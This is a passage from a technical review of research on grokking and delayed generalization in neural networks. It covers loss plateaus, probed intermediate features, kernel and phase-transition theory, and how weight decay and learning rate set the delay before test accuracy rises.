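For deeper networks, the researchers located the flat period from the training loss alone, as the period around the loss's peak in which the smoothed loss stayed within 3% of that peak. Their criterion required at least three quarters of the rise in test accuracy from 10% to 90% to fall within this period. The network also had to classify the training pairs correctly throughout the period, gain at least 0.02 in its Fourier fraction and finish with a test accuracy of at least 99%.

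| Network and task | Runs that met the criterion |
|---|---|
| Three hidden layers, p = 31 | 40 of 40 |
| Four hidden layers, p = 31 | 39 of 40 |
| Five hidden layers, p = 31 | 38 of 40 |
| Four hidden layers, p = 23 | 0 of 20 |
| Four hidden layers with 512 units each instead of 256, p = 31 | 0 of 4 |
| Three hidden layers, normalized gradients instead of polar steps, p = 31 | 0 of 20 |
| Three or four hidden layers, adjusted settings, p = 47 or 61 | 9 of 160 |

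Even the successes at p = 31 depended on tuning for each run. The researchers trained every network once, noted when its test accuracy reached 10%, and used that time to set the learning rate of the last hidden layer. They then retrained it from the same initial weights on the same data split. They thus used knowledge of when the network would generalize to make the jump in test accuracy occur while the training loss was flat.

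The runs with normalized gradients are the closest to ordinary training. They also took steps of a fixed length, but kept the gradient's balance between strong and weak directions. These networks still generalized, and their training loss kept falling while they did. This suggests that the flat loss depends at least partly on the polar steps. However, these runs used settings tuned for polar steps, and a separate search might find settings that produce a flat loss with normalized gradients.

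At p = 47 and p = 61, 155 of the 160 runs met a looser criterion, which allowed the training loss to rise but not to fall by much. In the networks trained on half of the table, the training loss rose as test accuracy improved, although a rising training loss would normally suggest that something had gone wrong. The median increase in loss ranged from 136% to 1,312% across the four combinations of prime and depth, though from a very low level.

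The transformer experiments show that the direction of the training loss may have little to do with generalization. The researchers trained a one-block transformer on 20% of the addition table modulo 113 and multiplied all its output scores by a single positive number, the gain. This changes the network's confidence but not which answer has the highest score, so the gain cannot directly change accuracy. The gain started at 2 and decayed toward 1 over several thousand updates.

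With the decaying gain, all 10 runs generalized while the network still answered every training pair correctly, and the training loss rose by a median of 33% during the main rise in test accuracy. Without the gain, the training loss fell by 7–10% during the same stage. With the gain fixed at 1.5, 2 or 3, it fell by a median of 17%, 27% and 44% respectively. Test accuracy reached at least 99.9% in all of these cases. The training loss could therefore rise or fall during generalization depending on the gain, which has no direct effect on the network's answers.

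The train-only refit was less useful here. In every run it reached 50% test accuracy later than the transformer, by a median of 1,200 updates. The refit gives equal weight to all 56 frequencies, but at that point the transformer's features carried useful information about only 7 to 13 of them, and the refit used the rest to fit the training pairs. When the researchers used the training data to pick the 8 strongest frequencies and kept only those, the refit was ahead of the transformer by a median of 700 updates. A refit that shows no progress is therefore only weak evidence that the features haven't improved.

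At the same training fraction, transformers with a second block generalized while their training loss rose, but they later began to misclassify training pairs, and their test accuracy fell. None of the 25 two-block runs in the planned experiments met the criterion.

These experiments show that a network's features can improve while its training loss is flat, but not how likely this is in other networks. The researchers looked for settings in which the two would happen together, and small changes to the task, the width or the update were often enough to stop that.

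### Quiet features

In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied more conventional training. They trained transformers on ten tasks with well-known step-by-step solutions, such as adding binary numbers, visiting the points of a network in a set order (breadth-first search) and finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. They did 18,544 training runs with a standard optimizer, AdamW, varying the model size and computing budget.

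As in Barak and colleagues' main experiments on parity, no model saw the same training example twice, so these are not cases of grokking. Training loss should also be close to test loss, because each training example is new to the model when the loss is computed. A plateau in the test loss is therefore also a plateau in the training loss.

For six of the ten tasks, the lowest test loss the researchers could achieve fell slowly or not at all as they increased the computing budget, then fell quickly. The same pattern appeared within single training runs. The early part of the curve was roughly flat for addition and three other tasks, and declined slowly for multiplication and breadth-first search.

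Naidu and colleagues then looked inside the models for the intermediate results that a standard algorithm would compute. In binary addition, one of these is the carry, the 1 that moves to the next column when a column adds up to 2 or more. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the carry from the model's internal activity on 10,000 examples that the model had not seen in training. They trained a separate probe for each layer and text position, and compared the results with those from probes of untrained models.

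The probes could detect some intermediate results before the loss began to drop. These quiet features, as Naidu and colleagues call them, included the carry in addition and multiplication, mostly for the first few digits, and the list of nodes still to explore in breadth-first search. Other intermediate results appeared only during or after the drop. In finding the stretch of numbers with the largest sum, for example, the models learned early whether the previous number was negative, but they learned the best running total only later.

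Naidu and colleagues suggest that quiet features do not reduce the loss because the tasks are all-or-nothing. In binary addition, for example, each digit of the answer depends on two input digits and a carry. A model that knows the carry and one of the input digits has only a 50% chance of getting the digit right, because the missing input is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The model could learn two of the three perfectly without reducing its loss, and then improve sharply when it learned the third.

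To test whether the models used these features, the researchers removed them. If a probe computes w·x + b from the internal activity x, they replaced x with the nearest activity for which the probe gives a 50–50 answer:

x* = x − ((w·x + b) / ‖w‖²) w

They then measured how much test accuracy fell compared with removing a random direction:

| Task and input size | Feature removed | Change in test accuracy (percentage points) |
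|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 digits | Carry | −41.2 |
| Addition, 32 digits | Carry | −50.4 |
| Addition, 64 digits | Carry | −75.1 |
| Addition, 16 digits | First input digit | 0.0 |
| Addition, 32 digits | First input digit | −92.7 |
| Addition, 64 digits | First input digit | −6.4 |
| Multiplication, 16 digits | Carry | −20.3 |
| Multiplication, 16 digits | First input digit | −0.05 |
| Largest sum, 64 numbers | Whether the previous number is negative | −4.1 |
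| Breadth-first search, 11 points | Points still to explore | −43.6 |

Removing the carry consistently had a large effect, so the models relied on what the probes had found. The results for the first input digit are harder to interpret, since removing it had no effect with 16 digits, a very large effect with 32 and a small one with 64. A model may keep this digit in several places, in which case removing one copy would do little.

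In a preprint of the same paper, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that the addition models had a test loss below one billionth before the removal, so they had already solved the task. The tests therefore show that the finished solution depends on the same kinds of features that appear during the plateau, but not that the arrival of those features determines when the loss drops. Many of the early features also became harder to read with the probes after the drop, and Naidu and colleagues suggest that the models may have replaced them with other representations.

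## What theory proves about plateaus, thresholds and timing

Experiments show that features can improve during a plateau in the particular networks tested. Proofs can establish when this must happen and what determines how long it takes, but they assume simplified networks and data, and their conclusions depend on those assumptions.

### Why fixed features need so much of the table

A neural network has a kernel of its own, the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For two inputs x and x′, it is the dot product of two gradients with respect to the network's weights:

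K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. In the lazy regime, the weights move so little that the gradients of the output with respect to the weights hardly change, so gradient descent produces nearly the same predictions as a kernel machine that uses the NTK.

In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) used this correspondence to study how much of the modular addition table a model with fixed features needs as training data. They start from the fact that one-hot encoding gives the numbers no order. A network with independent random starting weights would therefore learn the table equally well, on average, if the first numbers, the second numbers and the answers were each scrambled arbitrarily. A fixed kernel with the same symmetry must also do equally well, on average,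 on every scrambled version. But with n training examples, a kernel machine can produce only weighted sums of n similarity functions, which is too few to approximate most of those tables.

The theorem covers any kernel method that treats all these relabellings alike and whose kernel does not depend on the training data. There is a constant C such that, with fewer than Cp² random training pairs, the method's expected squared loss over the whole table is at least half that of a model that always outputs zero.

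This theorem does not prove that fixed features leave a model at chance. As Mohamadi and colleagues point out, a model can have a large squared loss without a large classification error, and they leave a bound on classification error as an open problem. The theorem also doesn't give the size of C. Many grokking experiments train on 30–50% of the table, which could be above C. However, more data would not help kernels that only count matching positions, because no other cell in a hidden pair's row or column holds its answer.

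The theorem needs both of its conditions, that the kernel is fixed before training and that the method treats all relabellings alike. Gradient descent on the network itself treats all relabellings alike, as Mohamadi and colleagues prove, but it can adapt its features to the table it is learning. An RFM also treats all relabellings alike. The theorem applies to its first fit, but from the second iteration its kernel depends on the training data. The theorem also doesn't apply to the kernel machine that Mallinar and colleagues supplied with random stripes. Its kernel was fixed before training, but the stripes gave the numbers an order, so it didn't treat all relabellings alike.

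Grokking also requires the model to fit its training data early. Mohamadi and colleagues study a version of the task in which the model sees a triple (a, b, c) and reports whether c is the sum. They prove that kernel regression with the NTK at random starting weights can reach zero training loss if the network is wide enough. With n training triples, the required width grows roughly as n/p. The result holds even if the labels follow no rule, so the model can fit the data this way without learning addition.

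Networks outside the lazy regime can learn from less data. Mohamadi and colleagues consider networks that fit the training pairs with close to the largest possible margin, relative to the size of their largest weight. The test error of such a network is at most of the order of √(p^(5/3)/n), up to logarithmic factors, so the number of pairs it needs grows as p^(5/3), which is slower than p². If we ignore the constants and logarithms, that is 25% of the table for p = 61 and 10% for p = 1,009. The share a fixed kernel needs does not shrink in this way. These percentages illustrate the trend and are not predictions for real networks.

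These results describe good solutions but not how long training takes to reach one. To connect them to grokking, Mohamadi and colleagues measured the NTK during training. It changed very little before the networks fitted their training data, and by orders of magnitude more afterwards. With smaller starting weights, the gap between the training and test curves disappeared, although training became slower. Both observations are consistent with the networks leaving the lazy regime late. But the total change in a kernel includes changes that don't improve generalization, so the measurement does not show when the useful features began to form.

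### Features that improve while the output stays near zero

*Awakening of the Buddha* (Akash Kumar, 2026) studies a plateau that does not involve memorization. Each update uses the exact gradient averaged over a Gaussian distribution of inputs, so training loss and test loss are the same quantity, called the population loss. The setting is closer to the parity networks of Barak and colleagues than to grokking.

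In one experiment, the target was SiLU(X₁)·X₂, where SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU function. Researchers call such a target the teacher and the network that learns it the student. The teacher depends on only two directions in the input, and Kumar scaled it so that a student that always outputs zero has a loss of 1. The student was a two-layer ReLU network with small random starting weights. The averages over 50 runs were:

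| | Start | Update 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | About 1 | About 1 |
| Alignment with the teacher's directions | 0.028 | 0.986 |
| Refit error | 0.829 | 0.455 |

Alignment compares the teacher's two directions with the two leading eigenvectors of the student's AGOP, the directions that most affect the student's output. The score is the squared cosine for the direction the student has captured least well, so it reaches 1 only if the student has found both. The refit error is the squared error of a new output layer fitted to the student's current features. Kumar rescaled each hidden unit to a standard size and applied the same limit to the new output weights at every checkpoint, so growth in the features cannot explain the improvement. However, the refit error did not fall steadily throughout the run.

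The explanation lies in the small starting weights. Take a hidden unit with input weights W and output weight A, and leave out its bias. While the network's output is close to zero, its error is nearly the whole target y, and the updates are approximately:

A ← A + h E[y σ(W·X)]

W ← W + h A E[y σ′(W·X) X]

Here h is the step size, σ is the ReLU function and E is an average over inputs. If A and W are a thousand times smaller, both updates are too, so the unit turns and grows at the same relative speed. But its contribution to the output, which depends on A multiplied by W, is a million times smaller.

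Suppose A and W both start at about 0.001, so each unit's contribution is about one millionth. Units that point in useful directions grow faster than the others. If both of their weights grow thirtyfold, their contribution reaches about 0.0009. These units then dominate the AGOP, because its leading directions don't depend on the overall size of the output. But an output of 0.0009 changes a loss of 1 by less than 0.002.

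The same reasoning suggests that smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau. Growth is exponential, so each tenfold reduction in the starting weights adds roughly the same number of updates before the output is large enough to matter. The loss is close to 1 in all these cases, so its level doesn't indicate how much of the plateau remains.

Kumar proves a version of this result for ordinary random starting weights, whereas the flat-loss theorems for classification need specially constructed ones. The teacher must be a sum of similar functions, one for each relevant direction, from a family that includes the cubic t³ − 3t. The SiLU experiment is therefore outside the theorem. If the width, input dimension, starting scale and step size meet a long list of conditions, then with high probability:

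- the loss stays as close to 1 as desired during a fixed period
- the alignment score rises by at least 0.5 within that period
- the refit error falls by more than 0.399
- the loss later falls below every value it had in that period.

The last guarantee is much weaker than the others. For a ReLU network and a single cubic direction, Kumar's formula guarantees a gap of only about 0.00000004 between the plateau and the later loss. The theorem proves that features can improve substantially while the loss is flat, but not that a sharp drop follows. Its conditions are also far from practice, since the starting weights and step size may have to be exponentially small. Kumar notes that the theorem gives no practical estimate of the computation or data required.

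A second theorem covers SwiGLU networks, in which each hidden unit multiplies two functions of the input. It applies to a much wider range of teachers but guarantees less. As the starting weights shrink, the AGOP's single leading direction comes arbitrarily close to the teacher's directions during the plateau.

### A threshold in the number of examples

A network may not find the right direction at all if its training set is too small. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, analyze how much data is enough when the number of training examples, n, and the number of coordinates in each, d, are both large.

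Montanari and Wang's main example is phase retrieval. The label is the square of one weighted sum of the coordinates, (θ·x)², and the learner has to find the direction θ. Because x and −x have the same label, the pulls toward θ and away from it cancel in the average gradient. They call such a direction "hard" and prove that after any fixed number of gradient steps, the weights remain essentially unrelated to the hard directions in the limit of large n and d. During these steps, the network can still reduce its training loss by partly overfitting.

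The gradient then becomes small, and further progress depends on the curvature of the training loss. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes this curvature, and a negative eigenvalue marks a direction in which the loss curves downward. Montanari and Wang prove that when n/d is above a threshold, the Hessian has, after enough steps, an isolated negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector points partly along the hard directions. Below the threshold, none of the eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues contains information about those directions.

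For phase retrieval with a single neuron, the threshold is about 6.0 examples per coordinate. Success rates in simulations with up to 4,000 coordinates agree well with this figure. The best known efficient algorithm needs only 0.5 examples per coordinate, so the threshold depends on the learning method as well as the data. Changing the loss function, activation function, starting weights or learning rate can move it.

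The threshold also affects timing. With random starting weights, the component along θ is typically about 1/√d. If it gains on the other components by a fraction g at each step, it needs about ln(√d)/g steps to become large. With 5,000 coordinates, that is about 430 steps if g is 1% and 4,300 if g is 0.1%. As n/d falls toward the threshold, the useful eigenvalue stops standing out and g approaches zero, so the delay grows without limit. Far above the threshold, Montanari and Wang expect a smaller gap between training and test loss during the plateau, which makes the phenomenon less visible without necessarily shortening the delay.

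Only part of this account is proved. The theorems describe the Hessian after a fixed number of steps, for Gaussian inputs and a network in which only the first layer is trained. A heuristic argument, supported by simulations, connects this result to what gradient descent does much later.

In a run with 5,000 coordinates and 87,500 examples, training loss fell first while test loss stayed near its starting value. Later the neuron learned θ and the gap closed, with both losses settling at around 0.6. This is grokking only in the looser sense that a gap between training and test performance opens and then closes, because the neuron did not fit the training data perfectly before it generalized.

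In this model, the curvature of the training loss contains information about timing that its value does not, which complicates the claim that the training loss cannot predict the transition. Anyone with the training data and the current weights could compute the lowest eigenvalues of the Hessian, but they would still have to find out which of the downward directions leads to generalization.

### The errors that weight decay leaves behind

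Montanari and Wang's model has no weight decay. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) argues that in many networks weight decay is what keeps the features changing after the network has fitted its training data.

Their theory applies to networks in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^D. A ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases has this property, with D = 2. Training uses squared loss and a penalty on the squared weights, with λ as the strength of the penalty relative to the loss. The penalty constantly pulls the outputs toward zero, so the network cannot fit the labels exactly. For a fixed NTK, Pracher and colleagues prove that the share of the target left as error in each eigenvector of the kernel approaches:

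Dλ / (Λ + Dλ)

Λ is the eigenvalue, which measures how easily the network can change its output in that direction. With D = 2 and λ = 0.001, the errors are:

| Eigenvalue Λ | Share of the target left as error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.0% |
| 0.01 | 16.7% |
| 0.001 | 66.7% |

The network can classify every training example correctly and still have large errors in the directions that its current features represent poorly. In a real network the kernel is not fixed, and these errors also change the kernel. To study this, Pracher and colleagues simplify the network to a single wave pattern that is useful for modular addition. If y is the size of that pattern in the target and Λ is the strength of the kernel along it, the slow part of training follows:

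dΛ/dt = 2λ [ay / (Λ + 2λ) − Λ]

The first term in the brackets comes from the remaining error and strengthens the pattern, while the second comes from weight decay and weakens it. The number a measures how strongly an error in the pattern changes the kernel. Pracher and colleagues assume that a is positive and roughly constant, and that the patterns hardly affect one another. They prove that the simplified equations have one stable end state, but they don't prove that a real network follows these equations.

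Because λ multiplies the whole right-hand side, weak decay makes the features change slowly. Converting from t to training updates brings in the learning rate, so the number of updates between fitting and generalization is roughly proportional to:

1 / (learning rate × weight decay)

Halving either one should double the delay. The rule fails when weight decay is strong, because the pattern then stops growing before it is useful. If the pattern must reach strength Λ_g for the model to generalize, generalization becomes impossible once the weight decay λ reaches (ay − Λ_g²)/(2Λ_g), and the delay becomes very long just below that value.

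The pattern grows smoothly in this theory, but test accuracy can still jump if most test examples become correct at about the same pattern strength. To explain the sharpness, the theory would need to prove that they do, and it does not.

Pracher and colleagues tested the timing rule on a grid of 7,560 small networks that learned addition modulo 23 with different learning rates and amounts of weight decay. Among the networks that generalized, the number of updates needed to first reach 10% test accuracy was proportional to 1/(learning rate × weight decay), as predicted. In a grid of 1,890 transformers, the number needed to reach 80% followed the same rule, although transformers don't have the scaling property that the theory assumes.

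The agreement supports the timing rule more than the explanation based on features. Pracher and colleagues acknowledge that linear models with weight decay, whose features are fixed, have the same timescale. The boundary they drew between networks that generalized and networks that only memorized also used constants fitted to that boundary rather than measurements of the kernel. Separate evidence shows that the features do change. In a network trained on half of the addition table modulo 97, wave patterns in the NTK became clearer between updates 3,000 and 20,000, mostly after training accuracy had reached its maximum.

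In this theory, the level of the training loss does not determine the delay before generalization. For a given kernel, the error left after fitting depends on the weight decay but not on the learning rate. Two runs with the same weight decay and different learning rates could therefore reach the same training loss and then need very different numbers of updates to generalize. This difference is partly due to measuring the delay in updates, since a lower learning rate also slows the initial fit.

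Small changes in the loss may be more informative than its level. The error along a pattern shrinks as the pattern grows, from about 17% at a strength of 0.01 to 2% at 0.1 in the table above. In the simplified model, a slow fall in the training loss would therefore reflect the growth of the features. To forecast a transition from that fall, someone would need to separate this pattern's contribution to the loss from all the others and know the strength at which the test examples become correct.

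### A late switch or steady change?

Pracher and colleagues present their work as a quantitative theory of the transition from lazy to rich training. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a late transition of this kind causes grokking, an explanation that does not rely on weight decay.

Their main evidence comes from changing the speed of feature learning directly. They multiplied the network's output by a number α and adjusted the learning rate so that the output initially changed at the same speed for every α. With a large α, a tiny change in the weights can fit the data, so the features barely change. When the network was learning ½(β·x)², increasing α lengthened the delay between the fall in training loss and the fall in test loss, and a small α removed it. Adjusting α had the same effect on handwritten digits and on the modular addition transformer of Nanda and colleagues.

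The delay also depended on the initial features. When Kumar and colleagues made them less suited to the task, the delay grew, but the final test loss was lower because the network had to learn better features. When the initial features already suited the task, the network generalized almost immediately.

These experiments also rule out weight decay, or a shrinking weight norm, as a general explanation of grokking. A two-layer network trained on 90% of the addition table modulo 23 grokked with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and the norm of its weights increased. Earlier researchers had linked grokking to large initial weights. Kumar and colleagues argue that large weights make training lazy, and that scaling the output can do the same. They do not derive a formula for when the switch happens.

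Mallinar and colleagues object that an RFM's features move steadily toward their final form from the beginning, with no lazy period before the jump. A sharp transition therefore does not require a late switch from lazy training to feature learning. The result is weaker evidence about neural networks, because an RFM has no lazy regime. Its algorithm replaces the feature matrix after every fit, whereas a network can change its outputs a great deal while its features hardly move.

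The objection is stronger for the neural networks that Mallinar and colleagues trained, whose AGOP alignment also improved almost from the start. This does not necessarily contradict the nearly constant kernels that Mohamadi and colleagues saw before their networks fitted the training data, because the two measurements are different. AGOP alignment does not depend on the overall size of the features and can rise because of small changes in a useful direction, while the change in the NTK adds up movement in every direction. The networks, losses and starting weights also differed, and Mohamadi and colleagues' results show that the starting weights can determine whether there is a lazy phase.

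Kumar and colleagues therefore have strong evidence that the speed of feature learning controls the delay in the networks they studied, but weaker evidence that features must stay fixed at first and then start to change. Slowing feature learning would still lengthen the delay even if features improved steadily from the first step and affected the test loss only once they were good enough. A plateau can also arise at the opposite extreme, as in Akash Kumar's student networks, where the starting weights are so small that the features form before the network has fitted anything.

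### What physicists mean by a phase transition

Many researchers call grokking a phase transition, but in physics the term has a stricter meaning than a steep curve. It refers to a change in the settled state of a system as a control variable such as temperature varies, and the change becomes truly abrupt only in an infinitely large system. In a first-order transition, such as the melting of ice, the state jumps and the two phases can exist side by side. In a continuous transition, the state changes without a jump, but its fluctuations grow without limit as the system gets larger. If the change stays smooth however large the system is, physicists call it a crossover.

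A plot of test accuracy against training time does not meet this definition, because time is not a control variable and a network that is still training has not settled. According to Pracher and colleagues, *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) analyzes a kernel that adapts to the data and relates grokking to a first-order transition. The analysis uses a mean-field limit, which ignores some of the fluctuations in a finite network.

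Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, looked for a phase transition in ordinary networks with a standard method from physics that compares systems of different sizes. For modular addition, they used the modulus p as the size and kept the transformer the same. The control variable was the fraction of the addition table used for training. They trained 50 networks with different random seeds for each combination of 13 prime values of p and 10 training fractions.

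To describe the settled state, they used the network's internal representations at the end of training:

m = log(variation in the five strongest directions / variation in all the others)

A high m means that the network has organized its representations around a few directions. It is 0 if the five strongest directions contain half of the variation, and about 2.2 if they contain 90%. The change in m became steeper as p increased, but that could also happen in a crossover, so Bi and colleagues used two further tests.

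One test uses a quantity known as a Binder cumulant, which summarizes how much m varies between seeds:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

The angle brackets denote averages over the 50 seeds. If there is a real transition, the curves of U for different sizes should cross at the same value of the control variable. They crossed at a training fraction of about 0.39. In a second experiment, with six primes up to 397 and more closely spaced fractions, they crossed at about 0.42 and the crossings were closer together.

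The other test uses the largest variation between seeds for each prime. As p grows, this peak should level off in a crossover but keep growing in a transition. In the second experiment, a formula for continued growth fitted better than one for levelling off, by 16.8 points on the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing models. That is strong evidence against the one levelling-off formula that Bi and colleagues tested, but other smooth crossovers might fit better.

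The type of transition is unresolved. At the two largest primes, the minimum of U was negative, which can indicate a first-order transition. But the values of m from different seeds formed a single group, whereas two coexisting phases should have produced two groups. Rubin and colleagues' proposal therefore remains possible but unconfirmed for these transformers.

The results also bear on the jump in accuracy that Mallinar and colleagues saw when they gave an RFM more training data. They accepted that the jump might be a mirage. They used a single modulus, and a real phase transition can look gradual at any one size. Repeating the experiment at several moduli would show whether the change becomes steeper as the modulus grows.

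Bi and colleagues measured the networks' final states, not how long they took to reach them, so a boundary near 0.4 doesn't predict when a particular run will generalize. The time may still depend on how close a run is to the boundary, because systems near a continuous transition often settle very slowly, and Montanari and Wang's model also slows down near its threshold. This may be why Power and colleagues found a sharp increase in delay when they removed a little data from their smaller training sets. Researchers could test this by measuring the delay on both sides of the boundary for several values of p.

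## Delayed generalization in models with fixed features

The delay that Pracher and colleagues predict from the learning rate and weight decay also occurs in linear models of the form f(x) = θ·φ(x), where training adjusts the weights θ but not the features φ(x). A late rise in a neural network's test accuracy is therefore not enough to show that its features have improved.

### A slow fall and a threshold

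*Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) studies linear regression without weight decay. The features are the inputs themselves, which have d independent Gaussian coordinates. A teacher model with random weights supplies the labels, and a student model learns to match it from n training examples.

New inputs vary equally in every direction, but a finite training set varies more in some directions than in others. Let ν be the variance of the training inputs along one direction, η the learning rate and t the number of steps. The student's error along that direction contributes to the two losses in proportion to:

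Training loss: ν exp(−4ηνt)

Test loss: exp(−4ηνt)

When ν is small, the student learns the direction slowly, because the gradient comes from the training data. The remaining error barely raises the training loss but contributes fully to the test loss.

Suppose that there are two directions, with ν = 1 and ν = 0.01, that the initial squared error is 1 in each, and that η is 0.01:

| Step | Training loss | Test loss |
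|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 2.00 |
| 250 | 0.009 | 0.90 |
| 2,500 | 0.004 | 0.37 |
| 12,500 | 0.00007 | 0.007 |

By step 250, the student has learned the first direction and the training loss is below 0.01. The test loss takes about 11,500 steps to get that low.

Levi and colleagues count a prediction as correct if its squared error is below a tolerance ε. Nothing changes in the model when the errors pass this threshold, so they call the jump in accuracy "an artifact of the definition of accuracy". This is the mirage argument applied to a model simple enough to solve exactly.

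The jump is sharper in models with more outputs. By their formula, a model with one output goes from 5% to 95% accuracy while its test loss falls by a factor of almost 1,000. If the loss falls exponentially from 1 and the threshold ε is 0.001, this rise takes 83% of the steps needed to reach 95% accuracy, so it would look abrupt only on a logarithmic time axis. With 50 outputs, each example's error is an average over 50 numbers, so most examples have similar errors and cross the threshold together. The same rise in accuracy then happens while the loss falls by only about half, which takes 9% of the steps. A model with fixed features can therefore have a sharp jump in accuracy even though its test loss falls slowly throughout.

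The delay depends mainly on the ratio r = d/n. For a very small tolerance and r below 1, the number of steps between the rise in training accuracy and the rise in test accuracy is approximately:

log(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²)

With η = 0.01, this is about 41 steps for r = 0.1, 720 for r = 0.5 and 56,000 for r = 0.9. A looser tolerance shortens the delay. If r is above 1, the training inputs do not vary in some directions, and the student never learns those directions. A fraction 1 − 1/r of the initial test loss then remains permanently, which is one third for r = 1.5.

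### How weight decay sets the delay

Weight decay can remove this remaining error. In a direction that the training data do not constrain, the gradient of the training loss is zero, so each update only shrinks the weight θ:

θ ← θ − ηλθ = (1 − ηλ)θ

Here λ is the strength of the weight decay. After k updates, the weight has shrunk by a factor of (1 − ηλ)ᵏ. To make it c times smaller, training needs

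k = log(c) / (−log(1 − ηλ)) ≈ log(c) / (ηλ)

updates. With η = λ = 0.01, a hundredfold reduction takes about 46,000 updates. By comparison, the error in a direction where the training loss has a curvature of 1 shrinks a hundredfold in about 450 updates. The model therefore fits its training data about a hundred times faster than it loses the unconstrained weights. Squared loss depends on the square of the error, so a hundredfold fall in the corresponding part of the test loss takes half as long, about 23,000 updates.

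Momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, shortens the delay. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives an exact formula for linear models and the approximation

k ≈ ((1 − β) / (ηλ)) log(c),

where β is the share carried over. With β = 0.9, the 46,000 updates become about 4,600. This holds if the momentum also accumulates the weight-decay term. If the optimizer applies weight decay directly to the weights, the factor 1 − β disappears.

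Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove in *To Grok Grokking* that this mechanism can produce grokking. Their model has random starting weights and fixed features that can express the target exactly. The theorem requires enough training examples, sufficiently more features than examples, and sufficiently small weight decay. Under these conditions, with high probability, the training error becomes small early, while the test error stays above a chosen level for a time that grows as 1/(ηλ) before eventually becoming small too.

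In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues used 100 examples, 1,000 features, a learning rate of 1 and weight decay (λ) of 0.0001. Their formulas predict that with these settings the training error falls below 0.01 within roughly 1,500 steps, while the test error stays above 0.01 for at least 12,000. The measured times followed the formulas when they varied the settings. Reducing the weight decay delayed generalization in proportion to 1/λ. Using fewer training examples also widened the gap between fitting the training data and generalizing, but by making the model fit the data sooner.

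However, this model had very little to learn, because the inputs and the teacher's weights were scaled so that the correct outputs were tiny. A model that always outputs zero would have a test error of about 0.001, already below the threshold of 0.01. The late improvement in these runs therefore comes mostly from the random starting weights fading. The theorem also covers targets for which outputting zero is not good enough.

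Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a two-layer ReLU network with 10,000 hidden units. They fixed the first layer at its random starting values, trained only the output layer on 100 examples, and used a single ReLU neuron as the teacher. Again, smaller weight decay delayed generalization, and fewer examples sped up fitting.

### When shrinking the weights lowers test error

Shrinking a weight that the training data do not constrain can improve test performance, worsen it, or leave it unchanged. For example, suppose a model has two input coordinates, and the second is zero in every training example. The weight on the second coordinate starts at 5, and weight decay slowly reduces it to zero. If the correct weight is 0, the squared error in the weight falls from 25 to 0 and the model generalizes late. If the correct weight is 5, the error rises from 0 to 25. If it is 3, the error falls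 from 4 to 0 and then rises to 9. If the second coordinate is also zero in every test example, the weight does not affect test performance.

Weight decay therefore produces late generalization when the unconstrained weights affect predictions on new inputs and are small in the correct solution. Kim uses the term "grokking subspace" for the directions in weight space that affect predictions on new inputs but not on training inputs, and proves that the late, slow part of the fall in test loss comes only from these directions.

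The linear model that Kam and colleagues trained to subtract modulo 97 shows how the mechanism can fail. With weight decay of 0.01 and 3,763 training pairs, its best test accuracy fell steadily as they added irrelevant waves:

| Number of waves | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,369 | 99.9% |
| 1,849 | 99.2% |
| 2,401 | 91.2% |
| 3,249 | 50.6% |
| 4,225 | 18.5% |
| 6,561 | 6.6% |

The runs that failed would not have succeeded with more training. At the end of training, a fraction (λ/(μ + λ))² of the target's squared size in each direction remains as error, where μ measures how strongly the training data constrain that direction. With λ = 0.01, this is 0.01% for μ = 1 but 83% for μ = 0.001. Adding irrelevant waves spreads more of the target over weakly constrained directions, where weight decay suppresses the correct solution along with the noise.

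The run with 2,401 waves shows that weight norms can be misleading evidence of progress. The part of the weights that the training data did not constrain shrank from 228 to 0.001 over about 25,000 steps, but test accuracy reached 91% by about step 10,000 and then stayed there. The researchers had represented each wave redundantly, and the shrinking weights were combinations that cancelled out in every prediction, so shrinking them could not change accuracy.

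Kam and colleagues report a result that is compatible with the theorem of Xu and colleagues, although they present it as a limit on that theorem. The theorem requires small weight decay and, for features of this kind, a training set that grows with the square of the number of waves. With thousands of waves, 3,763 training pairs may be far too few. Kam and colleagues tested only one value of weight decay, and they expect the delay to return as weight decay approaches zero.

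### Delays without weight decay

A linear classifier can also generalize late without weight decay, although the effect depends on the choice of test examples. Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, trained a classifier to separate two groups of points with a line. Late in training, only the points closest to the boundary have much influence. If one class has more of these points than the other, the line shifts away from its correct position by a distance of |b|/‖w‖, where b is the model's constant term and w is its weight vector. The constant term levels off while the weights keep growing, roughly as the logarithm of time, so the line moves back very slowly.

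On ordinary test points, accuracy reached nearly 100% within about 100 passes through the training data. On test points close to the boundary, it rose, then fell, and recovered only after about 100,000 passes. Vedantam and colleagues say they "do not observe grokking in its usual form".

Gning and Dohmatob's model, which has a faint core feature and many nuisance features, is a borderline case of a fixed-feature model because its inputs are fixed but the weight on the core feature is a product of two trainable numbers, u and v. Each number's gradient is proportional to the other, so if both start small, the product grows slowly at first, then faster. This can delay generalization even without weight decay. Too much weight decay can prevent generalization. With 400 examples, 360 nuisance features and a core feature of strength 0.01, the model never reached 95% test accuracy when the weight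 decay was 0.001.

Whether this counts as feature learning depends on the definition. The core feature is available from the start, but the model's neural tangent kernel changes as u and v grow.

### Comparison with the recursive feature machine

The fixed-feature models generalize late for different reasons than the RFM of Mallinar and colleagues:

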